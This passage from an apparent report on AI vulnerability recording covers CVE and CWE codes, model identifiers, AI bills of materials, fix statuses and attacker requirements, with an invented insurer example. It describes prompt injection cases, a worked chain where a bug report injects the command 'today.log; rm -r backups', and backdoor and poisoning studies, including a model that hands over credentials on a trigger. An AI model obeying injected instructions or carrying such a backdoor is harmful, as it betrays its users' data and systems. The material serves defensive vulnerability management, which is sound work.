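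The main reply to the worry about splitting is that one report can go to several places. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) suggests a coordination centre with subscriptions, so that Meta could receive every report tagged "Llama 3.3" and a government agency every report tagged as affecting cybersecurity. With *FLARE-AI*, the person reporting the flaw fills in one form and chooses the recipients. Software then converts the report for each one, so each database keeps its own rules. For a security vulnerability, the software can fill in the attack vector, the privileges required, the user interaction and the three security impacts for a CVE Numbering Authority. For a biased model, it can send AVID the harm category.

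The conversion will sometimes fail, because the databases' categories do not match exactly and some recipients will need details that the form does not collect. Several organisations have committed to receiving reports this way, but the designers have not yet measured whether it leads more people to report flaws or developers to fix them faster. Their evidence so far comes from interviews with 49 experts and from sessions in which security researchers used prototypes to report flaws they had already found.

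Routing also doesn't do the most valuable thing CVE does, which is to give each problem a single name. Each report has its own identifier, so two people who find the same flaw create two identifiers. Security researchers warned the designers that near-identical reports, with slightly different prompts, could flood the system, and suggested using software to recognise similar ones. Somebody would still have to decide which reports describe the same flaw. AVID's distinction between vulnerabilities and reports was meant to solve this problem, but it can't help with new flaws while AVID accepts only reports.

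## Naming the affected component, version and fix

To decide whether two reports concern the same flaw, readers need to know which system each report is about. A product name and a range of version numbers are usually enough to identify ordinary software, and they also work for some AI products. CVE-2024-3303, in a record reproduced by GCVE, concerns GitLab, a platform where programmers store and discuss code. An attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue, a discussion that only certain users can read. The flaw affects releases from 16.0 to just before 17.6.5, from 17.7 to just before 17.7.4, and from 17.8 to just before 17.8.2. An administrator can compare these numbers with the installed release to see whether to upgrade.

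The range is useful because GitLab numbers its releases and administrators can choose which one to install. Often an AI model's releases are not numbered and its users cannot choose which one to run.

### Where version numbers fail

Customers often can't see which version of a hosted model they are using, and the provider can replace the model without changing its name. Other hosted software has this problem too. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), guidance on listing software components, warns that hosted services change so often that a new list for every change could overwhelm both provider and customer.

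Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have the opposite problem. The original file stays the same, but other people make altered copies. Some fine-tune the model by continuing its training on their own examples. Others compress it by storing its numbers less precisely, so it runs on cheaper hardware. Whoever uploads the result chooses its name, which doesn't have to mention the original.

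Even an exact model name may not show where the fault is. Keller points out that the fault could be in the weights, the retrieval pipeline, the logic for calling tools, the dataset or the hosting configuration. Suppose the airline from the first section adds a line to its assistant's system prompt to allow refunds without a booking number. The assistant is now easier to abuse, but the versions of the model and the application code haven't changed.

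### What each identifier can pin down

A CPE name suits a commercial AI agent as it does other commercial software, but the National Vulnerability Database no longer routinely adds these names to vulnerability records. NIST (2026), the US standards agency that runs the database, reported that submissions of CVE records rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025. Since 15 April 2026, it has added details such as product lists only to records that meet its priority criteria. It still lists the rest, and users can request an analysis by email. A vulnerability in a little-known AI tool could therefore go without a CPE name unless the supplier provides one.

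Package URLs are more useful for open-weight models. Package URL's *PURL TYPES* defines a type for Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. One of its examples, shortened here, is:

`pkg:huggingface/distilbert-base-uncased@043235d6…`

The part after the @ is a commit hash, which identifies the exact contents of the repository at one moment. Unlike version numbers such as 17.6.4 and 17.6.5, commit hashes don't show which came first. If a record lists the affected versions only as "before commit 043235d6", a scanning tool needs the repository's history to tell which commits those are. One repository can also hold the same model in several file formats, and the Hugging Face type has no field for the format.

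Package URL can identify models in a company's own registry through its type for MLflow, a tool that tracks models during development. One example names the model and version as `trafficsigns@10`, followed by the registry's address. This suits an internal inventory, but outsiders usually can't look the model up.

A package URL is optional in a CVE record and, according to the CVE Program's 2025 workshop summary, has to accompany an older type of product identifier. The version goes in a separate field, so a tool has to combine the package URL and version to find the right commit.

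A hash of the weights identifies the file itself. Software computes a short string from the file's contents, and any change to the contents almost certainly produces a different string. Renaming the file has no effect. The hash and the package URL therefore respond differently to what people do with a model:

| What someone does | Package URL with commit | Hash of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Uploads an identical copy under another name | Changes | Stays the same |
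| Edits the description in the repository | Changes | Stays the same |
| Converts the weights to another file format | Changes | Changes |
| Compresses or fine-tunes the weights | Changes | Changes |

A hash is better for finding exact copies of a backdoored file, but it can't help find a fine-tuned copy that may have the same backdoor, because the copy's hash is unrelated to the original's.

Customers of a hosted model can't compute its hash because they never receive the file. Some providers offer dated snapshots, along with a general name that always points to the latest model. A record should give the snapshot. Package URL similarly recommends identifying a Docker image, which is a packaged application, by its hash rather than its tag, because people can move a tag to a different image. A dated snapshot identifies a model less reliably than a hash does, since customers have to trust the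 provider not to change the model behind it. The provider might also change the filters or serving software around an unchanged snapshot.

For hosted services, the most useful version entry may therefore be a period of time. With an entry such as "Affected from 09:00 on 3 June to 17:30 on 9 June", customers would know which logs to search, even if the provider never numbered its changes. A prompt or document store that changes every day could have the same kind of entry. But customers would depend on the provider to publish these entries, and OpenAI, for example, generally doesn't assign CVE identifiers to problems on its own servers.

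### Bills of materials for AI

A software bill of materials lists a product's components, so the product's owner can check whether a newly reported vulnerability affects any of them. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), made up of experts from national cybersecurity agencies, published voluntary minimum elements for a bill of materials for AI, which add to the usual list of software. These elements cover the AI system, its models and datasets, the infrastructure it runs on, its security controls and its performance, as well as the bill of materials itself.

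For each model, the list should include a name, a version, the producer, at least one identifier and a hash of the weights or another model file. It should also describe the model's lineage, such as the model it was fine-tuned from. If the producer gives no version number, the list's author should enter "unknown". CISA asks authors to distinguish information they don't know from information they are withholding. This helps customers, who can press a supplier to disclose a withheld model name but may have to test a model of unknown origin.

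CycloneDX and SPDX are the two document formats in wide use. In CycloneDX, a model is a component of type "machine-learning-model", according to *Minimum Elements*, a proposal for automatically checking AI bills of materials. A model card can be attached to that component, and training datasets can be listed as separate components of type "data". SPDX has its own profile for AI. Either format can hold the identifiers discussed above, so the choice of format matters less than whether suppliers fill in the identifiers.

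The G7 elements also cover some of what surrounds a model, including databases, external services and the flow of data between components, but they have no separate element for the system prompt. A supplier could treat the prompt as a configuration file, which CISA allows in a bill of materials, and publish its hash. Customers could then see that the prompt had changed without being able to read it.

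The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group considered including an element for how much an AI system can decide on its own, which would help in judging the damage from a compromise. It left the element out, noting that countries may handle autonomy differently, including through safety requirements. A customer therefore can't use the group's elements to find out whether an agent needs approval before acting.

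### A flaw passed down to a commercial agent

This invented example shows how these entries could work together. A laboratory publishes an open-weight model called Alder. Another company fine-tunes Alder on insurance letters and publishes the result as ClaimsReader. A software supplier compresses ClaimsReader and builds it into ClaimsDesk, an agent that reads letters and issues payments. An insurer buys ClaimsDesk.

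One version of Alder turns out to have the flaw imagined earlier: a short phrase in a document makes it call whatever tool the document names, though the previous version ignores the phrase. The insurer has never heard of Alder. To learn about the flaw, it needs a chain of entries like this:

| Where the entry appears | What it records | Value |
|---|---|---|
| CVE record for Alder | Affected package | `pkg:huggingface/alder-lab/alder` |
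| CVE record for Alder | Affected version | Commit `3f9c…` |
| Bill of materials for ClaimsReader | Model it derives from | `pkg:huggingface/alder-lab/alder@3f9c…` |
| Bill of materials for ClaimsDesk 4.2 | Model it includes | The compressed model, with the hash of its file |
| Bill of materials for ClaimsDesk 4.2 | Model the compressed copy derives from | `pkg:huggingface/claims-co/claimsreader@b71e…` |
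| Insurer's inventory | Installed product | ClaimsDesk 4.2, with its CPE name |

The insurer's scanning tool starts from ClaimsDesk 4.2 and finds the compressed model. It follows the two derivation entries to ClaimsReader and then to Alder, where the package and commit match the CVE record. The hash doesn't help with this search, because the compressed file is different from Alder's. The insurer can use it later to confirm which file it is running.

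The chain is most likely to break at a derivation entry. Hugging Face model cards have a `base_model` field, which is listed in the source code of projspec, a tool that reads project metadata. ClaimsReader's developer could name Alder there. But if the field contained only the repository's name, nobody could tell whether ClaimsReader came from the vulnerable version of Alder or the earlier one that ignores the phrase.

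The official guidance is also inconsistent about derivation. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group says a dependency entry should show when one component is "largely derived from" another. Two months later, CISA's general guidance defined a dependency as a component that another needs to operate. ClaimsReader doesn't need Alder's file to run, so a supplier who followed this definition literally could leave Alder out. However, CISA also advises authors to record borrowed code as if it were a local copy of the original project, and the same advice would make sense for borrowed weights.

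Omitting a component from a bill of materials could do harm, because CISA wants customers to be able to conclude that a vulnerability doesn't affect them if the vulnerable component isn't listed. The insurer would wrongly conclude that it was safe. CISA also lets authors exclude files that aren't code, and a supplier might think this applies to weights. A bill of materials for an AI system should probably have to list every model and its known ancestors, and mark any ancestry that isn't known as "unknown".

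A match would still not prove that ClaimsDesk is vulnerable. Fine-tuning or compression might have weakened the behaviour, removed it or made it worse. But a match would give the insurer good reason to ask and the supplier good reason to test. The supplier could publish the result in a Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) document, a machine-readable statement of whether a vulnerability affects a product. VEX has four statuses: not affected, affected, fixed and under investigation. *Utilizing SBOM for Transparent AI Risk Communication*, by Helmer, Fink and Poretschkin, examines bills of materials as a way to pass information about risks and recommended mitigations along such a chain of companies.

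The CVE Program has been testing another way to publish the answer. In a pilot described in its *CVE Announce* (2026), selected suppliers add to an existing CVE record how the vulnerability affects their own products. ClaimsDesk's supplier could add its product to the record for Alder, and the insurer would find the information on both in one place. The pilot's designers worried about a sharp increase in data and about suppliers contradicting one another. Popular models could make both problems worse, since one model may have very many descendants. The programme scheduled a formal review for August 2026 to help it decide whether to continue the pilot.

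Even complete entries are useful only if tools read them. Expel's *The AI CVE exploitation evidence story* lists vulnerabilities in Anthropic's Claude products and reports that scanning technology covered only 44% of them. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group likewise says that a bill of materials isn't enough unless it is connected to scanning tools and security advisories. Yet the group's bill-of-materials element for known vulnerabilities can be just a fixed link to the provider's security page, which someone would have to check manually.

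If ClaimsDesk used a hosted model instead, the chain would be shorter and weaker. The supplier could list the external service, but might have to enter "unknown" for its version and hash. The insurer would then depend on the model's provider to warn the supplier and on the supplier to pass on the warning.

### What counts as a fix

The insurer also needs to know what has been done about the flaw. For conventional code, the number of the first fixed release is often enough. Expel lists a command injection in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that Anthropic fixed in version 1.0.20, and a data exposure vulnerability for which users should update to 2.0.65. Prompt injection has no first fixed release, and Expel describes Anthropic's response to it as layers of control beyond the model.

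**Retraining.** Alder's developer could train the model to ignore the phrase and publish new weights. This addresses the behaviour at its source, but the insurer would get the fix only after ClaimsReader's developer fine-tuned the new version of Alder and ClaimsDesk's supplier compressed and tested the result. Retraining can also change how the model handles ordinary letters, so each company has a reason to delay.

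A separate program could filter out documents that contain the phrase. The supplier could probably add this filter within hours, without changing the model. But it protects only the systems that use it, and an attacker may get past it by rewording the phrase.

Narrowing permissions is more dependable when an attacker rewords the hidden instruction. If ClaimsDesk needs a person's approval for every payment, the wording matters much less, provided the person checks properly. However, requiring approval slows the work, and the model remains vulnerable, so a hostile letter could still distort the summary the person relies on.

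The laboratory could also withdraw Alder, which would stop new downloads from its own page but leave every existing copy in place, including the one inside ClaimsDesk. It should keep publishing the hash and commit of the withdrawn version, or people will find it harder to recognise the copies they have. Withdrawing a hosted model removes it for every customer at once, but they then need a replacement.

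There is good reason to doubt that retraining alone will protect a model against varied prompt injections. The CWE entry on the subject, reproduced in CIRCL's *CWE 1427*, explains that language models treat all instructions as legitimate, so there is "often no way" for a model to recognise the malicious ones. This explanation is general and doesn't test a particular fix. It applies better to the susceptibility all language models share than to Alder's phrase. An earlier version of Alder ignored that phrase, so a later one might too, but it is hard to know whether the new version has learned to ignore hidden instructions of this kind or only this one phrase.

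Fixes to ordinary code also fail. Participants at the CVE Program's July 2026 forum said they were spending more time on sloppy or incomplete fixes. But a programmer can often see what is wrong with a fix by reading the changed code, while nobody can confirm a fix by reading a model's weights. A developer who calls a model "fixed" should therefore say what was tested. The least demanding test is to repeat the original phrase. Better tests would reword it, translate it, move it to another part of the document and try it with different tools. The stored samples that Cattell and Ghosh proposed for retesting AI flaws could be a starting point.

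VEX's "affected" and "fixed" are too coarse for these responses. A record could use more specific values:

| Status | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No fix yet | The vulnerability remains, and nobody has found or released an adequate response | ClaimsReader, until its developer retrains it |
| Fixed | The component no longer has the vulnerability, according to stated tests | A new version of Alder that ignores the phrase and its variants |
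| Mitigated | The vulnerability remains, but controls block every known way to cause harm with it | ClaimsDesk, if it can't call any tools while it reads outside letters and a person checks its output |
| Partly mitigated | Controls block some attacks or limit the harm | ClaimsDesk, if a filter blocks only the published phrase |
| Not fixable in this component | No available change to the component would remove the cause | Any current language model's general susceptibility to hidden instructions |

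Each component needs its own status. In the example, Alder could be fixed while ClaimsReader has no fix and ClaimsDesk is partly mitigated. A single status of "fixed" for the CVE record would be true of Alder but would mislead the insurer. The record should also give the date, the evidence and whether customers have to do anything.

"Not fixable in this component" is the value most open to abuse, because a supplier could choose it to avoid expensive work. The supplier should give a reason and name the component where protection belongs. The value should also be open to revision, since a new training method might make a fix possible. An entry marked "mitigated" should likewise describe the protections in place. AIVSS, for instance, lowers a score by up to a third for strong protections, and readers can't judge that reduction without knowing what the protections are.

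Getting suppliers to complete such a field may be harder than agreeing on its values. According to Jerry Gamblin's analysis, presented at the CVE Program's 2025 workshop, more than 85% of CNAs provide full CVSS scores and CWE data, but they do less well on software identifiers and patch information. The insurer needs these last two most.

### Can the model be the affected component?

People who want to keep the existing schemes disagree about which component to name. NVIDIA would almost always name the application or framework, partly because it thinks CVE identifiers are for "discrete, fixable weaknesses". On that view, a model shouldn't have a record for a weakness that can't be fixed in the model. The CVE Program's rules are more permissive because they don't require a fix.

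NVIDIA's position also relies too much on fix status. A component can be at fault even if no one can repair it, and whether it can be repaired may change while the fault stays the same. If retraining did not fix the problem with Alder's phrase, the insurer would have even more need to know that ClaimsDesk contains Alder.

People who want to extend the existing schemes have less need to settle the question. Microsoft's and OWASP's severity ratings both fit ClaimsDesk better than Alder, because Alder can't issue a payment by itself. Under either approach, a record can still name Alder as the source of the flaw and leave the severity to be judged separately for each agent that contains it.

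Supporters of separate AI flaw records are the most willing to accept models as affected components. AVID already takes reports about models, with or without a security impact, so it could record both Alder's phrase and a bias that ClaimsReader had inherited from Alder. AVID would still have to identify versions and descendants, because an insurer would need the same chain of entries to discover either problem.

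NVIDIA's one exception also requires that chain, because if a deliberately backdoored model may have a CVE record, people who use fine-tuned copies of it need a way to find out. The case for recording a model's commit, hash and ancestors therefore doesn't depend on how often models should have CVE identifiers. The three positions differ on which component the record should name as affected, but a record that lists both Alder and ClaimsDesk, each with its own status, would give the insurer what it needs under any of them.

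## Recording the cause separately from the attack

A vulnerability record has to identify the faulty component and describe what is wrong with it. For AI systems, the description is often just "prompt injection", a term with three meanings. It can mean a weakness in how an application gives a model untrusted text, which lets the model mistake the text for instructions. It can also mean the attack technique of writing text that a model will mistake for instructions. Some people also use it for the outcome, as when a security team says an email "prompt-injected" its assistant, meaning that the assistant followed instructions in the email.

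Three CVE records show why the difference between cause and attack matters. CIRCL's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* includes one for REMS, a monitoring product. GCVE reproduces the other two, for the programming environment Eclipse Theia and the workplace chat software Mattermost. All three describe the attack as prompt injection.

| Product | What the attacker does | Outcome | CWE codes in the record |
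|---|---|---|---|
| REMS | Logs in and types instructions to a chat assistant | The assistant reveals its system prompt | CWE-1427 |
| Eclipse Theia | Plants prompt files in a code repository that the victim opens | Stolen data or arbitrary commands | CWE-829 and CWE-1427 |
| Mattermost | Logs in and injects a prompt through an AI plugin | Data stolen from a server the victim can reach | CWE-1426 |

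The repairs have little in common. Theia's developers have to stop a stranger's files from replacing the assistant's instructions, while Mattermost's have to limit which domains the model can contact. A customer who searched for "prompt injection" would find all three records but learn almost nothing about either repair.

This confusion predates classification schemes for AI vulnerabilities. According to MITRE's *Twenty Years of Community-Developed Cybersecurity Weakness Knowledge*, before CWE, similar problems had different names, and some descriptions covered the method of attack or the consequence instead of the underlying condition. In 2006 a forerunner of CWE sorted more than 1,500 CVE records into about 290 recurring types. Attack patterns now have a separate catalogue, CAPEC. But in Help Net Security's *The case for fixing CWE weakness patterns instead of patching one bug* (2026),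 Alec Summers, who leads the CVE and CWE projects at MITRE, said that analysts sometimes still choose a CWE code that describes a vulnerability's outcome instead of its cause.

### CWE's entries for AI

CWE version 4.20, released in April 2026, has a "view" for AI, which is a selection of entries for people who build or buy AI products. According to MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*, it holds 17 of the catalogue's 944 weaknesses. Thirteen are familiar from other software, such as path traversal and missing authorisation. The other four are specific to AI:

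| Code | The mistake | Can analysts use it in a CVE record? |
|---|---|---|
| CWE-1039 | An automated recognition system doesn't properly detect or handle inputs that someone has altered to make it misidentify them | Yes, after careful review |
| CWE-1426 | A product doesn't adequately check a generative model's output against its security, content or privacy policy | MITRE discourages it |
| CWE-1427 | A product builds prompts from outside data in a way that stops the model telling that data from the developer's instructions | Yes |
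| CWE-1434 | A product runs a generative model with settings that cause an unacceptably high rate of wrong or unexpected outputs | Yes |

MITRE also lists three of the four, all except CWE-1039, among the general weaknesses that often appear in products without AI. This is probably an oversight, since a product without a language model can't build a prompt for one.

CWE-1039 covers evasion. MITRE asks for careful review because the entry is broader than it normally wants for a CVE record, but no narrower one exists. GCVE's *CWE 1039* gives the example of a biometric login feature that accepted spoofed data. The faulty "product" in the entry could be the whole application, which is compatible with NVIDIA's argument that applications should detect hostile inputs, but an analyst could also blame the recognition system itself.

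CWE-1434 is unusual because it can cause harm without an attacker. It could cover settings such as temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words. If a hospital set the temperature too high and its AI assistant began to invent doses, a record could list the cause and the outcome and leave the attack field empty.

The guidance on CWE-1426 is harder to follow. MITRE's *Improper Validation of Generative AI Output* says that the entry may change a lot and that people often misinterpret it. In version 4.17, MITRE recommended CWE-77, command injection, for most prompt injection cases, even though it had published CWE-1427 one version earlier. Two careful analysts reading different pages of the official guidance could therefore give the same vulnerability different codes. The inconsistency is limited because MITRE classes CWE-1427 as a type of CWE-77. Some organisations use CWE-1426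 anyway. For example, GCVE's *Improper Validation of Generative AI Output* lists it for a vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code.

CWE-1427, *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, seems the obvious code for prompt injection, but MITRE advises that a different code might be needed if the real problem is a jailbreak or a prompt built from third-party sources that the product should not have trusted. The second exception could cover EchoLeak, in which an outsider's email contained instructions for Copilot. However, MITRE also warns in the same entry about untrusted text from outside sources such as Wikipedia, which suggests that CWE-1427 does cover such cases.

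Analysts have dealt with this by using two codes. The Theia record adds CWE-829, including functionality from an untrusted source. The record for DeepSeek-Reasonix, an open-source AI tool, adds CWE-349, accepting untrusted data along with trusted data. These pairs describe the problem better than CWE-1427 alone because they record both that the product trusted the wrong source and that the model could not distinguish untrusted input from trusted input.

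The latest version, CWE 5.0, is dated 28 October 2026 and has 956 weaknesses. It still includes the AI view, according to MITRE's *CWE List Version 5.0*. MITRE's *News & Events* (2026) announced a new data format in which an entry can give the phase of AI development where a weakness arises or where testers can detect it. CIRCL's copy of CWE-1427 already uses "AI: Training" and "AI: Prompting". Editors can also label the role of an alternative name, and draft test data from MITRE (2026) includes the label "Attack-Focused". That label would suit "prompt injection", because MITRE already describes it in its text as an attack-oriented term that people use regardless of the underlying weakness.

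### Control and data

MITRE acknowledged in version 4.20 that common AI attacks are still difficult to distinguish from the weaknesses behind them. It attributes this mainly to research having concentrated on attacks, their effects and ways to limit them. Terms also vary, and there may be too few real cases with enough detail to reveal a pattern. Limited access to code is probably part of the difficulty. A researcher can demonstrate a prompt injection by typing into a chat window, but may need the code that builds the prompt and handles the output to find the cause.

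The AI specialists Alie Fordyce and Kate Farris suggested a deeper reason in a blog post for Cisco. They wrote that control and data are generally not distinct in modern AI systems, which makes weaknesses harder to identify and manage. A conventional program separates its instructions (control) from the material they work on (data), whereas a language model receives both together.

MITRE's editors think this distinction is "not necessarily as deep" as AI researchers suppose. CWE classifies weaknesses mostly by insecure behaviour, which can come from a product's design, code or configuration, or from what a model learned from data. The editors add that many public reports of AI vulnerabilities involve ordinary weaknesses in the surrounding software.

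Prompt injection has a good precedent in SQL injection, which also happens because a program lets data act as instructions, and which CWE has classified for years. MITRE compares many prompt injection cases to second-order SQL injection, in which an attacker first stores hostile text in a database. The application later retrieves the text, trusts it because it came from its own database, and inserts it into a query. A program that runs a model's output as code has much the same flaw, because it trusts text that an attacker may have influenced. The developer can often fix the unsafe execution with conventional methods.

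The argument is weaker for remedies for the model. One of MITRE's examples for CWE-1427 is a program that asks a chatbot to explain the difference between two CWE entries. An attacker adds a request for a poem about parrots to one of the entry numbers. MITRE's solution is to accept only "CWE-" followed by digits, which works because every valid input has that form. An email assistant can't use this solution because an email can contain almost any sentence.

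In another of MITRE's examples, an agent that tells jokes has a secret token in its system prompt, and reveals it when a user asks what it knows about its secret. MITRE suggests telling the agent to refuse such requests. It says this significantly mitigates the risk, but that confirming the dangerous behaviour is gone requires thorough testing and continuous monitoring. Its better suggestion is to keep secrets out of the prompt, which protects the token however the attacker words the request. This fix also suggests a different main cause, which is that the developer put a secret where the model could repeat it.

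MITRE is therefore right that CWE can classify AI weaknesses by behaviour, but CWE-1427 often doesn't lead a developer to a reliable repair.

### A chain of three weaknesses

CWE defines a chain as a set of weaknesses that an attacker must be able to reach one after another to produce an exploitable vulnerability. For example, a software company's assistant might read bug reports from the public and display log files through a tool. An attacker could submit a report telling the assistant to display a log called `today.log; rm -r backups`.

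1. The application pastes the report into the prompt without adequately separating it from the developer's instructions, and the model does what the report asks. This is CWE-1427.
2. The model asks the tool to display a file with that name. The application passes on the request without checking that such a log exists, which is CWE-1426.
3. The tool inserts the name into an operating system command, making `cat today.log; rm -r backups`. The semicolon separates two commands, so the computer displays the log and then deletes the backups. This is CWE-78, operating system command injection.

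An analyst who recorded only one code would direct the developer to one repair:

| Only code recorded | Likely repair | What could still happen |
|---|---|---|
| CWE-1427 | Mark bug reports as untrusted and train the model to ignore instructions in them | A reworded report gets through, or another program sends the tool the same file name |
| CWE-1426 | Check each file name the model requests against a list of logs | Another program sends the tool the same file name |
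| CWE-78 | Pass the file name in a way that prevents the computer from treating it as a command | A report makes the assistant display a confidential log |

Fixing the CWE-78 weakness would stop this attack most reliably, but the assistant would still follow instructions from strangers. A record with only CWE-1427 could do more harm, because the developer might think the problem was unavoidable in language models and overlook a bug that a programmer could fix in an afternoon.

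In MITRE's examples, prompt injection (CWE-1427) leads to different weaknesses. In a framework for connecting language models to other software, it led to server-side request forgery (CWE-918), in which an attacker makes a server fetch an address they choose. In a library that turns questions into database queries, it led to code injection (CWE-94). Recording only the final weakness would make it impossible to count how often prompt injection was the way in, while recording only CWE-1427 would make the two cases look the same.

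A CVE record can hold several CWE codes, but the list doesn't show the order in which the weaknesses occurred. The DeepSeek-Reasonix record lists CWE-1427 before CWE-349, although accepting the untrusted data (CWE-349) presumably happened first. Numbering the codes by order of occurrence would solve this.

MITRE's advice against using CWE-1426 is also a problem here, because an analyst who followed it would have to leave out the middle of the chain. In one of MITRE's own example chains, an interface for ChatGPT fails to check the model's output (CWE-1426), and this leads to cross-site scripting (CWE-79), in which an attacker's code runs in someone else's browser. MITRE could reasonably allow CWE-1426 as a link in a chain and discourage it as the only cause.

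The example also includes a weakness outside the chain. A tool for displaying logs doesn't need permission to delete backups. This weakness falls under CWE-250, execution with unnecessary privileges. MITRE lists "Excessive Agency", OWASP's term for AI agents with too much power, as another name for it. Removing the permission would protect the backups even if the developer fixed nothing else.

The CVE rules call for a separate identifier for each independently fixable problem, so several codes don't necessarily belong in one record. If other programs can send file names to the tool, its command injection is a vulnerability even without the assistant and should probably have its own identifier. The assistant's record could then refer to that identifier.

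### Catalogues organised by attack

MITRE ATLAS, the catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes what an attacker does. Its tactics are the attacker's aims at each stage, such as getting initial access, running something on the target or taking data out, and its techniques are ways of achieving those aims. Last Week in AI, a news digest, counted 84 techniques across 16 tactics in February 2026. An incident usually involves several techniques, so investigators can use ATLAS to describe it step by step.

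NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2, 2025), separates predictive AI, such as an image classifier, from generative AI. It groups attacks largely by whether the attacker wants to stop the system working properly (availability), make it give wrong outputs (integrity), or learn private information (privacy). For generative AI it adds misuse, which includes jailbreaks. It also considers the stage of learning that the attacker targets and what the attacker knows and can access. The taxonomy is better suited to comparing types of attack than to describing how an incident unfolded.

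The two catalogues can't replace CWE, since one attack can exploit many weaknesses. *Prompt Injection*, a page from a project called Gurple, maps the attack to one ATLAS technique, AML.T0051, and one code in NIST's 2025 taxonomy, but to six CWE entries. Besides CWE-1426 and CWE-1427, these include three general kinds of injection and a failure to encode output. An analyst has to enter the weakness and the attack separately, because software can't yet fill in one from the other. D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of defensive techniques, has a page for CWE-1427, but the page lists no related attack techniques.

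A poisoned model shows how differently the three catalogues describe one case. According to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), the security company ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, using a public dataset and a rented processor. When someone ran the model in a coding agent and it encountered the trigger, it handed over the project's credentials. Suppose an attacker published such a model and a company downloaded it. An analyst could code the case as follows:

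| Catalogue | Likely entries | What they describe |
|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | Poison AI Model, Publish Poisoned Models, AI Supply Chain Compromise | How the attacker made the backdoor and got it to the company |
| NIST | Model poisoning, a type of supply chain attack; harm to integrity, then to privacy | The kind of attack and what it harms |
| CWE | None of the four AI entries; possibly CWE-345, insufficient verification of data authenticity | What the company failed to check |

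The CWE entry depends on how the model reached the company. Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend checking a cryptographic signature to confirm that a downloaded model is the one its developer published. CWE-345 would be accurate if the attacker had replaced Alibaba's file with an altered copy and the company hadn't checked the signature. It would be misleading if the attacker had openly published the model under a new name and signed it, because the signature would be valid.

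The same weakness, failing to verify a download, can also leave a company open to a different attack. Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters, in the memory that some newer models use to recall what they learned. Like the previous attack, this produced a poisoned model, but the method was different, and someone investigating where a backdoor came from would want to know which method the attacker used.

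### Attacks without an obvious cause

None of the four AI entries in CWE 4.20 is about poisoning or model extraction. It is debatable whether these attacks have a cause that CWE could record.

The argument for recording a cause is that somebody usually failed to take a precaution. A company that retrains its spam filter every night on corrections from anonymous users has accepted untrusted data with trusted data, so CWE-349 fits. MITRE notes that CWE-1427 can arise in training if developers don't account for malicious inputs, so it does not restrict weaknesses to handwritten code. NVIDIA attributes extraction to unrestricted queries and overly detailed outputs, which existing codes can describe, such as CWE-799, improper control of interaction frequency. The operator could limit queries or return less detail.

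The argument against recording the cause separately is that both attacks can succeed when nobody has made a recognisable mistake. ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* describes a study by the Alan Turing Institute, the AI Security Institute and Anthropic in which 250 tampered documents were enough to plant a backdoor in a language model. The number did not grow with the size of the model or the amount of clean data. The backdoor mainly made the models produce gibberish, and a more elaborate one might need more documents. Still, a developer training on a large part of the public internet can't realistically inspect every document closely enough to find 250 bad ones. If every such developer is recorded as having "insufficient verification", the code doesn't distinguish careless developers from careful ones.

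Extraction raises the same doubt. The attacker collects answers that the service is supposed to give, and a patient attacker can stay within any limit that ordinary customers would tolerate. Membership inference is similar. Glexia, a security company that republishes CWE entries, lists it as a possible consequence of CWE-1039. This is a poor fit because an attacker can infer membership from a model's responses to ordinary inputs.

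Each answer is right in some cases, and the choice should depend on whether the analyst can name a specific missing precaution that would have made a difference. The analyst can name one for the nightly spam filter but may not be able to for a model trained on the public internet, even if the attack on it was real and the harm serious.

The cause field should allow "none identified", with a note on what the analyst checked. If analysts have to choose a code for an extraction attack, many will probably pick CWE-200, the exposure of sensitive information, which only repeats the outcome. CWE's editors could also use groups of similar attacks with no identified cause to find where a new entry is needed.

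## Describing what the attacker needs

Even when analysts can't find the cause of an attack, they can usually work out what the attacker needed. Copying a model through its public interface requires an account and a great many queries, while planting a backdoor requires a way to change the training data. A customer who reads only "model extraction" or "poisoning" can't tell whether a stranger could carry out the attack or only an employee could.

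The things an attacker needs, such as skill and access, vary independently. A junior employee may have little skill but full access to a model's weights, while a highly skilled outsider may have only a chat window. A single rating of "low" or "high" capability would describe neither well. A record could have six fields: what the attacker must know, which part of the system they must reach, how many queries they must send, how much money and computing power they need, how skilled they must be, and what another person must do.

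### Knowledge and point of access

NIST (2025) sorts attacks on AI into three categories by how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and architecture. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing beyond what they learn by querying the model. Gray-box attacks cover anything in between, such as when the attacker knows the architecture but not the weights.

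The gray-box level is too broad for a record, because a developer may publish a model's architecture in a paper but keep the weights private. It would be more useful to record the most sensitive thing the attacker must know: the weights, the architecture or only the model's outputs. Some services' outputs include a confidence score for each answer, which helps an attacker judge whether a small change to an input is working.

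NIST also lists what an attacker can control, which fits the second field fairly well:

| Point of access | What the attacker can do | Nearest NIST category |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Add or change examples from which the model learns | Training data control |
| Weights | Change the model itself | Model control |
| Queries | Send inputs and read the outputs | Query access |
| Retrieved content | Change a document or web page that the system will read | Resource control |
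| Tools | Change a tool or the results it returns | No separate category; results could come under resource control |
| Supply chain | Change code or a component before the developer uses it | Source code control, for predictive AI |

The table needs one more row for "testing data control", NIST's term for an attacker's ability to alter a model's input, for example by putting stickers on a road sign. The value "queries" would be wrong for this attacker, who may have no way to query the car's model.

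Reading a model's weights is also different from changing them. NIST counts openly downloadable weights as a form of model control, which makes sense when people remove the refusals from their own copy. But altering a downloaded copy doesn't affect the copy a bank is running, so a record about the bank's system should list public weights under knowledge rather than control.

Some attacks need more than one point of access, so the field should accept several values. To use a backdoor in an image classifier, for example, an attacker has to tamper with the training data and later get the model to process an image containing the trigger.

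### Where CVSS fits

CVSS version 4.0 covers some of these needs and leaves out others:

| Field | Closest CVSS metric | Fit |
|---|---|---|
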